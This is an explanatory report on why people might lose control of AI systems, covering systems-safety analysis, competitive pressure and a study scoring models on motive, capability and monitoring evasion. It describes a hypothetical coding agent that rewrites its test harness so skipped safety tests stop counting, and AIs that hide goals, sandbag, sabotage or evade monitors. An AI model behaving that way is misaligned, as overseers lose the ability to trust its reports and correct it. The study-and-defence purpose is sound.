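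Limits could also protect the leading companies. Under the draft treaty, a company that had already trained a powerful model could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not legally train a rival. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. Waiting periods avoid much of this problem because they slow only the companies at the frontier and let others catch up. Limits that companies agree among themselves are more troubling because competition law often forbids rivals to coordinate. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

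Another objection is that researchers learn about safety by studying capable models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thinks the same reasoning now supports slowing down. An extra year or two would let researchers study systems that already misbehave in informative ways. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict capabilities research but leave existing models available to study. Researchers could still miss problems that appear only in stronger models, but Scher and colleagues think nobody can safely discover those problems by experiment.

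A temporary limit could also lead to a sudden jump in capability once someone lifts or breaks it, if companies keep improving their algorithms while the limit stops them from using the results. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would reduce it by limiting algorithmic research as well. They point out that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier, and that governments could lift the limit gradually.

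## Treating loss of control as a failure of organisations

Any limit on an AI system's access or training depends on people to set it, people to notice when it stops working, and people with enough authority to respond. Specialists in systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems, begin with these people and their duties. They see an accident as a whole organisation's failure to keep a system within safe bounds, which can happen even when every part of the system works. On this view, a list of a model's capabilities and propensities leaves out many causes of loss of control.

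Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, set out this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She calls her accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers in the aviation, defence and car industries widely use the accompanying hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, uses the accident to explain her model. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed the liquid could not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic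 system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, as designed, which trapped the gas inside. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves.

The safety equipment worked as designed, so looking for what broke explains little. Leveson looks for causes at three levels. The lowest level is the events themselves, such as the build-up of gas. The middle level is the conditions that directly produced those events. The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, partly because nobody had given them a figure for how fast the temperature was rising. The top level is the reasons those conditions existed. Managers had not trained the operators to restart the plant, and government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents. Causes at the top level matter most for prevention because they can lead to many different accidents.

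Engineers who use fault trees usually divide a system into parts and combine the chances that each part fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts behave the same together as they do alone. They give the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled rental cars when they were carried on ferries. Neither the devices nor the ferries had failed, but the cars could not drive off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

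### The control loop

Leveson describes an organisation as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, a team or software) acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its understanding of the process, and uses feedback to keep that model up to date.

The Mars Polar Lander crashed because of a fault in such a loop. Its software was supposed to shut down the engines once the spacecraft landed. When the legs unfolded, they vibrated and set off the touchdown sensors, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) includes a teaching diagram of the crash, in which false feedback leads to a wrong picture of the process and then to the fatal command.

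When the controller is a manager or a team, Leveson adds that it must be responsible for a safety limit, have the authority to enforce that limit, and be accountable for the result. A safety team that has to ask another department to switch off a model is responsible for the limit but lacks the authority to enforce it.

### A coding agent and its own tests

Suppose an AI developer uses a coding agent to maintain its software, and retests the agent every month. The agent has to pass 95% of 1,000 safety tests to keep its access to the company's code. One night, 60 of the longest tests run out of time and the testing software crashes. An engineer asks the agent to stop the crashes, and it rewrites the software to skip unfinished tests, which had previously counted as failures.

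The agent passes 931 of the 940 tests that finish:

Old rule: 931 / 1,000 = 93.1%

New rule: 931 / 940 = 99.0%

The agent therefore keeps the access it would have lost under the old rule. The 60 skipped tests were the ones that checked whether the agent interferes with monitoring during long tasks.

STPA begins with the losses that the company is unwilling to accept, in this case people losing control of the company's own code. The analysts then look for hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. The hazard here is that an agent can influence the tests used to evaluate it. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that no agent may change those tests unless someone independent approves the change.

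Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which sets out who controls what and how they learn whether it is working.

| Who | Duty | What they can do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Ensure that the company manages catastrophic risks | Demand information and impose penalties | A quarterly summary |
| Board | Decide how much risk to accept | Set the 95% rule and give people authority | The monthly score |
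| Safety team | Judge whether the agent is safe to use | Suspend the agent | The monthly score |
| Engineer | Keep the testing software running | Accept or reject the agent's changes | Each change, with the agent's explanation |

Everyone in the table has a duty, a power and some feedback. But only the engineer can see that the tests have changed, and judging the agent's safety is not her job.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. The safety team's power to suspend the agent illustrates the four ways an action can be unsafe.

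| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The team does not suspend the agent because the score looks good |
| Wrong | The team suspends an older model that monitors the agent, so nothing is watching it |
| Mistimed | The team suspends the agent three weeks late, after it has changed other safety software |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The team lifts the suspension before anyone has run the 60 tests, or keeps it for so long that engineers turn to a tool nobody monitors |

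Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. To explain why nobody suspended the agent, they would work upwards from the engineer. She read the agent's explanation, saw that the crashes had stopped and accepted the change. Nobody had told her that an unfinished test could be a warning. The safety team saw a percentage but not the number of tests behind it, and believed that nobody could change the scoring without its agreement. The board had set a pass mark but had never decided who was in charge of the scoring rules. The regulator had asked for a summary of the results, but not for the names of people who could change the tests.

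Each explanation suggests a remedy. The engineer could show "940 of 1,000 tests completed" beside the score, which might take an afternoon. The board could require the safety team to approve any change to the scoring, and the regulator could ask who holds that power. None of these remedies depends on a more careful agent, although such an agent might have pointed out the skipped tests.

The forum essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which borrows the title of Leveson's book, recommends this habit of looking upwards, which it calls "think up the chain". Its author modelled the risk of loss of control at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, where the team started some of that work from one of Leveson's general diagrams of a control structure. The essay gives no results from the modelling, but it does point out a problem at the top of the chain. Leveson warns that safety standards can take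 years to change, and AI may change too fast for them. She would rather company managers took responsibility, with government stepping in if they can't or won't.

### Causes in each part of the loop

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, considered how the presence of an AI system could make each part of the control loop fail. (Lead author Steve Barrett is not the Barrett who drew a fault tree with Baum.) They took the simplest case, in which people control a single system that contains an AI.

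| Part of the loop | Some of the causes they identified |
|---|---|
| How people decide what to do | Safety rules are missing or out of date; people relax them after a quiet period; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; people decide more slowly than the AI acts |
| People's picture of the AI | They are wrong about its goals or abilities; they do not realise that it behaves well only during tests |
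| The AI itself | It obeys only the orders that do not interfere with its goals; it refuses an order because it judges the order unsafe |
| The channels for orders and feedback | The AI manipulates an identity check so that the real controller appears to be an impostor |

The table includes misalignment and deception, but also several causes that require no bad behaviour from the AI. People might know they should switch a system off but leave it running because it earns too much money. They might also take a year without accidents as proof that their precautions were unnecessary, when they had been lucky.

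The table covers capability mainly through people's mistaken beliefs about it. People who underestimate a model will make their safeguards too weak, and people who overestimate it may rely on it for work it cannot do. Making the model less capable would help with the first mistake but could make the second more dangerous.

Barrett and colleagues also describe how controls can decay long before an accident. An organisation may build up several weaknesses until some event exposes them all at once. Following Leveson, they argue that investigators should not concentrate on preventing that event, because the next accident may have a different trigger. They recommend regular audits to find weaknesses earlier, and procedures for checking the safety of each change.

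Their table covers only part of an organisation. It leaves out most of what managers and regulators do, interactions between AI agents, and people who act maliciously. They tried the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in online chats, and found that many of its entries applied. They devised both the table and the case, so this is weak evidence that the table would work as well elsewhere.

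### Duties without a named owner

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined more of the organisation than the previous study did. Sean Fillingham worked on both studies, so they are not wholly independent. The team described a typical leading AI developer using public sources, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then applied three systems-safety methods to a coding agent that the company uses internally.

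One of the three methods, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), is a way of checking a plan for gaps. For each safety measure, they looked for the person or system that carries it out and the feedback that would show whether it works. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published descriptions of technical measures such as monitoring and code review were fairly complete, but four duties had no named owner:

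- keeping the rules on what the model can access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of them
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 24 hours if the threat is imminent and otherwise within 15 days

California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to find out who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned all four duties without saying so publicly, but a regulator could not tell this from the public documents.

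The technical measures also lacked owners. For example, software can block any command outside an approved list, but Carlucci and colleagues found nobody whose stated job was to maintain that list. If staff add one exception a week, the list will have 52 more entries after a year. Code reviewers might never notice the growth because they judge one change at a time.

Other organisations have had trouble with rules that nobody clearly owned. MIT's *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), an STPA study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, identified seven weaknesses in how the department manages the software that helps doctors make decisions. One was that nobody was clearly responsible for the software's clinical rules.

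Carlucci and colleagues also report an imbalance of authority. A senior safety officer can approve the temporary use of a model before a full audit, but they found no named counterpart with the power to reduce a model's use. Their own table lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" deployment when deciding whether to scale up, so the gap is limited to pausing a model already in use, which is no named person's job. The invented company would have the same gap if the board had never given the safety team the authority to suspend the agent.

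### How working controls wear down

Carlucci and colleagues also used STPA, to examine how people might use their powers badly. In one of their scenarios, the safety staff stop an agent correctly but too late. Delay is a realistic concern. In early 2026, OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but a person might not see an alert until 30 minutes after the agent had finished. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take 180 more actions in that time. A slow approval process would add to the delay.

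The remaining method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which engineers use to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify four ways good controls could weaken without anyone breaking a rule.

One is for several controls to drift together. Suppose the engineer, a code reviewer and an automated monitor each miss one bad change in ten, independently of one another. All three then miss about 1 in 1,000. Over a year, the number of changes grows, people get tired of false alarms, and the company relaxes its rules, until each check misses three in ten:

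0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

The company now misses 27 bad changes in 1,000, although no single check has become more than three times worse. Pressure to work faster helped cause all three declines.

Switching to a new model can suddenly open a similar gap if the company's monitors are still calibrated to the old one. The agent's work can also distort later checks. As it writes more of the company's code and tests, reviewers come to treat its habits as normal and may stop noticing its systematic mistakes. The fourth problem is that reviewers tend to read the agent's explanation along with the code, and so check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could do this, so giving the engineer fewer changes to review might not have saved the 60 tests.

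Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, although FRAM normally relies on watching how people work. They did not confirm that any of this is happening inside a real company. To find out, they recommend that developers regularly report figures such as the delay between an alert and a response, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. Auditors would see the full data in confidence and the public would see a summary, because the details could help an attacker.

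### Setting priorities without probabilities

A company that used these methods could end up with a very long list of problems. Carlucci and colleagues produced about 250 loss scenarios for their simple control structure before merging them into about 30 types. They gave no probabilities and deliberately left the ranking to people inside companies who have records of past incidents.

Leveson defines risk by how well an organisation's controls enforce its safety limits, not by the chance of a failure. She argues against using probabilities because software and people do not fail at random the way a worn valve might. Even for physical parts, estimated probabilities can be badly wrong. The maker of one aircraft battery estimated that a certain kind of failure would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

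This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a safety team that can make only one change still has to choose which one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) suggests concentrating on the losses that matter most to the company. That ranks losses by severity but doesn't help the team choose between two ways of preventing the same loss. For that, the company needs at least a rough idea of how much each change would help. To get one, analysts could use STPA to find scenarios and then add them to a fault tree, which would also make the tree less likely to omit an important scenario.

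The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, which may have affected which scenarios they considered. They reply that STPA makes analysts write down their judgements so that others can check them. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best available method when there is little data and the possible harm is severe. Both replies are reasonable, but a direct test would be more convincing. Two teams could analyse the same company separately and compare their lists.

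Comparisons with older methods offer some support for STPA. Leveson and Thomas report that it identified every cause that the older methods did, and many more, in all the evaluations they cite. But they helped develop STPA, and Leveson writes that very few comparisons have been scientific. In the comparison she considers most useful, an experienced team used HAZOP, a standard method in the chemical industry, to examine part of a fertiliser plant. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a fire.

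Cost may be less of an obstacle. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers used STPA part-time for five months. They found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Agents that plan against their controllers

Unlike Shell's reactor at Moerdijk, a misaligned AI agent might look for weaknesses in its developer's procedures. Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, which would be false of an agent that adapted its behaviour to escape monitoring. STPA is less limited here. Leveson says that analysts can use it for deliberate harm as well as accidents, and Barrett and colleagues include in their analysis an AI that hides its goals until it has a good opportunity to act on them.

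Including such an agent in the analysis doesn't mean that people can stop it. Suppose analysts find and close 95 of 100 equally dangerous gaps in a company's controls. If accidents happened at random, this would remove 95% of the risk. But an agent searching for a gap could still use any of the other five.

The forum essay raises the same problem on a larger scale. A reactor can't influence its regulators, but an AI system could in principle affect every level of the structure meant to control it. It could alter the logs its operator relies on, help lobby lawmakers, or spread propaganda that makes public debate less reliable. AI could also weaken oversight by replacing human researchers, since a company with fewer staff has fewer potential whistleblowers. According to the essay, loss of control usually starts with a breach at one level and then spreads to others. A map of the organisation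 can help people defend against this by showing which channels an agent could attack.

Barrett and colleagues reply that people already use control structures to manage something more intelligent than themselves. A chief executive, for example, controls an organisation whose thousands of employees know far more than any one person. But they concede that an AI may be much faster and able to deceive on a larger scale. Thousands of employees are also unlikely to share a hidden goal, whereas thousands of copies of one misaligned model might.

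Their other reply is that the analysis could show that no control structure would work, and designers would then know not to build the system. This would be valuable only if the analysts could recognise such a system in advance. They can draw a feedback arrow from an agent to its safety team without knowing whether the agent's reports are honest. To find that out, they would still need evidence about the agent's propensities.

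## Competition and incentives as causes of the other causes

A company can fix all its checks on a coding agent, only for them to weaken again when a rival announces a better product. Some researchers therefore look for the underlying causes of loss of control in competition between companies and between countries, the money people save by handing decisions to AI, and harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. They think these pressures strongly influence how capable AI systems become, what companies let them do, and how closely anyone monitors them.

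### How pressure reaches the nearer factors

Suppose two companies plan to release a coding agent in the spring, and thorough safety testing would take three months. If both companies test, neither gains an advantage, but if only one does, its rival gets three months of sales without competition. Each may therefore skip the tests, although both would prefer that both ran them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) blames similar competitive pressure for several industrial disasters. Ford was losing customers to foreign carmakers and planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. The company put the petrol tank where it could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried to match Airbus with a more fuel-efficient aircraft. It did not adequately test a new control system or train pilots on it, and two crashes killed 346 people.

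Even a company without competitors has less reason to invest in safety when others bear much of the harm. Suppose monitoring an agent costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected damage, of which the company would bear only $5 million. Monitoring is worthwhile for society but loses the company money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes this as a market failure and adds that companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed or hard to trace.

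Governments can face a harsher choice. In a hypothetical example from Hendrycks and colleagues, with invented figures, military leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. The leaders might accept the 10% risk, even if losing control could mean human extinction. The example shows how a country could knowingly take a risk that it would not take without an enemy.

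| Pressure | Effect on capability | Effect on permissions | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between companies | Companies release stronger models sooner | Customers expect an agent to have as much access as a rival's | Companies cut testing short |
| Rivalry between countries | Governments resist limits that a rival might not adopt | Armed forces let AI systems respond to attacks automatically | Events move too fast for commanders to check |
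| Savings from handing over decisions | Investors put money into AI instead of training people | AI systems choose suppliers and staff | Companies stop paying for reviewers |
| Harms that fall on others | Developers' plans leave out part of the risk of a stronger model | Wide access looks cheaper than it is | Monitoring looks like poor value |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls competitive pressures risk amplifiers because they can make many kinds of accident more likely, regardless of the capability or fault involved. But competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability and customers' demand for reliable systems can push companies to make their systems safer. Analysts therefore have to show in each case that competition changed a company's testing, access rules or release date.

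### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by asking who is responsible and what they expected to happen.

| Type of harm | Who is accountable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | Trading programs from many companies interact and briefly wipe $1 trillion off US shares, as in 2010 |
| Bigger than expected | Creators who expected no major impact | Someone leaks artificial hate speech that a company generated to test a filter |
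| Worse than expected | Creators who expected a large benefit | An email assistant learns to make its users distrust one another |
| Wilful indifference | Creators who expected harm but did not intend it | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who intended harm | Terrorists build an AI system for an attack |
| State weaponisation | A government that intended harm | An army uses AI in a war |

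The categories cover every case because each one comes from a yes-or-no question. Critch and Russell admit that this alone doesn't make them useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. The categories are useful in practice because different kinds of accountability call for different remedies. An auditor can investigate a wilfully indifferent company, but when several companies' programs cause a crash together, an auditor may find nothing wrong at any of them. For such cases, Critch and Russell want institutions that can observe how AI systems interact across the world.

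Their main story about diffused responsibility shows how competition could lead to loss of control. Companies begin using AI to help managers, then to replace them. Those that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices and fail. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other because those deals are faster, until together they can mine, build and transport everything they need. By the time people realise that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, society depends on the companies too heavily to shut them down. Nobody planned this outcome, and each company made choices that helped it survive.

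The classification records who was accountable but not why they acted as they did. A developer in a hurry might fail to notice a danger, or might notice it and release the product anyway. Critch and Russell would put those two cases in different categories, although the same competition could have caused both.

### A common cause in numbers

Suppose an AI developer has a 10% chance each year of releasing a model with a dangerous capability it has not tested for, a 10% chance of giving the model too much access, and a 10% chance of failing to monitor it. A serious accident requires all three failures in the same year. If they are independent, the chance is 0.1%:

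0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose the developer is in a close race with a rival in one year out of five. In a race year, each failure has a 40% chance, and in a quiet year only 2.5%. The average for each is still 10%, because (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 2.5%) = 10%. But the chance of all three together is much higher:

(0.2 × 0.4³) + (0.8 × 0.025³) ≈ 1.28%

This is about 13 times the first answer, although an analyst who looked at each failure separately would still put it at 10%. More than 99.9% of the risk now comes from race years, so the value of a safety measure depends on whether it works during a race.

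| Change | Chance of all three failures in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.28% |
| Halve one failure's chance in every year | 0.64% |
| Halve one failure's chance in quiet years only | 1.28% |
| Make races half as frequent | 0.64% |
| Make races milder, so each failure has a 20% chance instead of 40% | 0.16% |
| End races, so every year is quiet | 0.0016% |
| Prevent one failure completely | 0% |

Making races milder makes all three failures less likely at once, so it leaves only a quarter of the risk that would remain after halving the chance of one failure. Making races half as frequent is no better than halving the chance of one failure, because the remaining races are just as dangerous. If the developer can prevent one failure completely, it doesn't need to do anything about the race.

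Few measures are that reliable, but an imperfect one can still be valuable if competition does not affect it. Suppose an outside body takes over the monitoring and fails 15% of the time, whether or not there is a race. The developer's own monitoring fails less often, 10% of the time on average, yet the switch cuts the total risk from 1.28% to 0.49%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers often prioritize safety techniques that fail for different reasons from existing ones, even if the new ones fail more often.

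The example assumes that nothing else links the three failures in a given year. Its figures are also invented, and nobody has measured how much a race changes the real ones.

### Passive loss of control

Competition could also cause people to lose control even when every AI system does what its users want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this might happen. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

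AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can depend less on their people. They add that even dictators have needed human police and soldiers, who could refuse an order.

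Replacing people with AI can lead to further replacement. If accountancy students see firms replacing bookkeepers with AI and choose other careers, a firm that wants a person to check its accounts ten years later may not be able to find one. Kulveit and colleagues call the early part of this process anticipatory disinvestment, because people stop investing in human skills before AI has fully replaced those skills.

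A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could also use AI profits to lobby against rules that protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people can't count on politics to correct the economy, or on culture to correct politics, when AI is weakening human influence over all three.

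In the milder outcome of gradual loss of control, people stay rich but lose most of their say over what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford basic necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that this kind of loss of control has no single agent or defining event behind it. Preventing it would therefore largely involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

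The argument depends on companies with less oversight beating those with more. If an AI system makes expensive mistakes, the opposite should happen. A reviewer who costs $60,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of errors is worth employing. But if a better model makes only $20,000 of errors, the company saves money by dismissing her, even though society loses another person able to do the work without AI. So the commercial case for oversight, on which Narayanan and Kapoor partly rely, may weaken as AI improves.

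*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. An economic crisis, for instance, might halt investment before people lost much influence. Kulveit and colleagues also support their case mainly with historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, which show that the process is possible but not how fast it would happen.

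### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are unusually direct evidence that competition can change a safety policy. Since 2023, the policy had implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep its models' risks acceptably low. Anthropic removed this language in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In the policy's text, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem".

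Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic will now adopt stronger safeguards only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. This nearly meets the standard test for calling competition a cause, because the policy describes how Anthropic would behave if the competition were different.

Competition was not the only reason for the decision. Anthropic said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. According to CNN (2026), Kaplan suggested that the decision was more about safety than competition, because stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". But part of his argument was that rivals were "blazing ahead", so the two explanations overlap.

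The change was also smaller than it may sound. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and that a footnote in the old policy already allowed it to lower them if rivals lacked similar ones. Competition changed a promise about future models, but this is not evidence that any current model became less safe.

Evidence about testing comes closer to showing an actual safety failure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites evaluations that were meant to give early warning of catastrophic risks but came only after the models were released. It suggests that managers probably give too much weight to short-term revenue. That is plausible, but poor planning could also explain late tests.

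*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how people behave in a race. In the experiment, paired players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

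Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players. In their fullest model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

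A new experiment is needed to confirm these findings, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their predictions had failed. Every pair was in a race, so the experiment could not compare racing with not racing. The setbacks affected only the player who took the risk, but an AI accident could harm millions of people who had no part in the decision.

Companies have sometimes accepted delays. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei was defending his company at the time, but a four-month delay is a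 substantial setback in this industry.

These cases show that competition does not determine every decision. Both companies were among the leaders, so the cases are weaker evidence about what a company would do if it were losing. Competition can also spread good practice. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed.

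### Changing the incentives

If competition and damage that companies don't pay for cause the more immediate failures, governments can try to change what companies gain from taking risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making developers legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. In the monitoring example, a company that had to pay for all $50 million of the expected damage would have a financial reason to spend $10 million to prevent it. Liability also lets each company look for the cheapest way to reduce the harm.

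Liability is less suited to catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and no court will award damages after human extinction. Bengio and colleagues add that victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that developers, app makers and users may share responsibility. Courts can also be slow. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that juries returned landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube only in 2026, long after social media companies had begun racing for users.

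Insurance could make companies pay for risk before an accident. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, proposed that AI developers jointly own an insurance company. Each would then have a financial reason to check the others' safety, and the insurer could set minimum standards. But if the developers shared a hidden weakness, they could all suffer losses at once, and the insurer might not have enough money to cover those losses.

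Common rules deal with competition more directly. If the law required both companies in the first example to test for three months, neither would fall behind. A rule that slowed the development of more capable models would work the same way. The rules have to cover everyone who competes, since companies may otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, because a company that would fall behind if it alone were careful should want a law that makes its rivals careful too.

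Reducing rivalry between countries requires agreements between governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country's behaviour affects how likely its rival is to race, so restraint could reduce the danger from both sides. But each side has to believe the other's restraint is sincere. In September 2026, Donald Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. That same month, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) described American executives' calls for a slowdown as an attempt to keep their market dominance, and pointed out that their companies were still expanding their computing power. Inspections could reduce this distrust, though Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination can require long negotiations and limit countries' freedom to choose their own rules.

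### Objections to starting with incentives

Incentives may change too slowly to help. A treaty or a new liability law can take years, while a developer can revoke an agent's password today. If dangerous systems are only a year or two away, faster measures like this may be the only ones that take effect in time. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that companies and countries will have more reason to evade limits on AI as its economic value grows, and they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

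Incentives are also hard to measure. The pressure on a developer cannot be counted like the servers its agent has access to, so it is easy to blame competition for almost any accident after it happens. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of disasters that happened without much competition. The space race had largely ended when the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, and the Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor without international competitors. Ending the race between AI developers would therefore not remove the need for good engineering and well-run organisations.

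The most practical objection is that companies can use competition as an excuse. Executives who say that no company can slow down alone may be right about a long pause, but many safeguards would delay a company far less. An engineer could spend an afternoon making a safety score show that 60 of the tests never finished, and no rival would gain much from the delay.

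## Can the factors be measured, and do they predict failure?

A company can count the servers its agent has access to and measure how long alerts go unread. Nobody has a comparable measure of competitive pressure. An AI system's capabilities and propensities fall in between, because researchers have to infer them from its behaviour in tests. Those tests help to prevent loss of control only if the results predict what the system will do after deployment.

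### A score for three factors

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University in Beijing and other institutions, published an attempt to check this. They divided the three factors in their framework into 13 aspects and measured these with 29 tasks. They then combined the results into one risk score for each model and compared the scores with how often the models failed in simulations.

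| Factor | Aspects | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy | The model consistently picks one option in a dilemma. Researchers then add a threat to its survival to that option and see whether it switches |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | The model repairs faults in real software |
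| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding abilities), deception, persuasion, sabotage | The model has deleted a script and must explain why. Researchers count how often a monitor accepts a false, harmless-sounding explanation |

Each task gives a result between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for riskier behaviour. Huang and colleagues averaged the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiplied:

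Score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.14. A zero for any factor would make the score zero, as it should if loss of control requires all three conditions.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five Chinese developers, and the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These are not probabilities, so 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control. The researchers consider the scores too low to enable loss of control, but they do not establish what score would be high enough.

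The models were much better at noticing monitoring than at acting against it, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness but only 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for sandbagging. The factors were also not separate. When Huang and colleagues let three of Alibaba's Qwen models reason before answering, the models' motive scores rose by 18% to 33%, and their capability scores generally rose too.

### How well the scores matched failures

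The simulations covered four kinds of danger, with five scenarios for each kind and 20 versions of each scenario, or 400 cases in total. In one scenario, an agent running short of memory can shut down another program on the same computer and tell its monitor that this was routine. An agent failed a case if it carried out the dangerous action and the monitor, OpenAI's older model GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

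| What Huang and colleagues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall score with its average failure rate | 0.84 |
| Scores with failure rates across all models and scenarios | 0.57 |
| The same, where agents change AI models in unauthorised ways or seize resources | 0.51 |
| The same, where agents sabotage rival programs | 0.55 |
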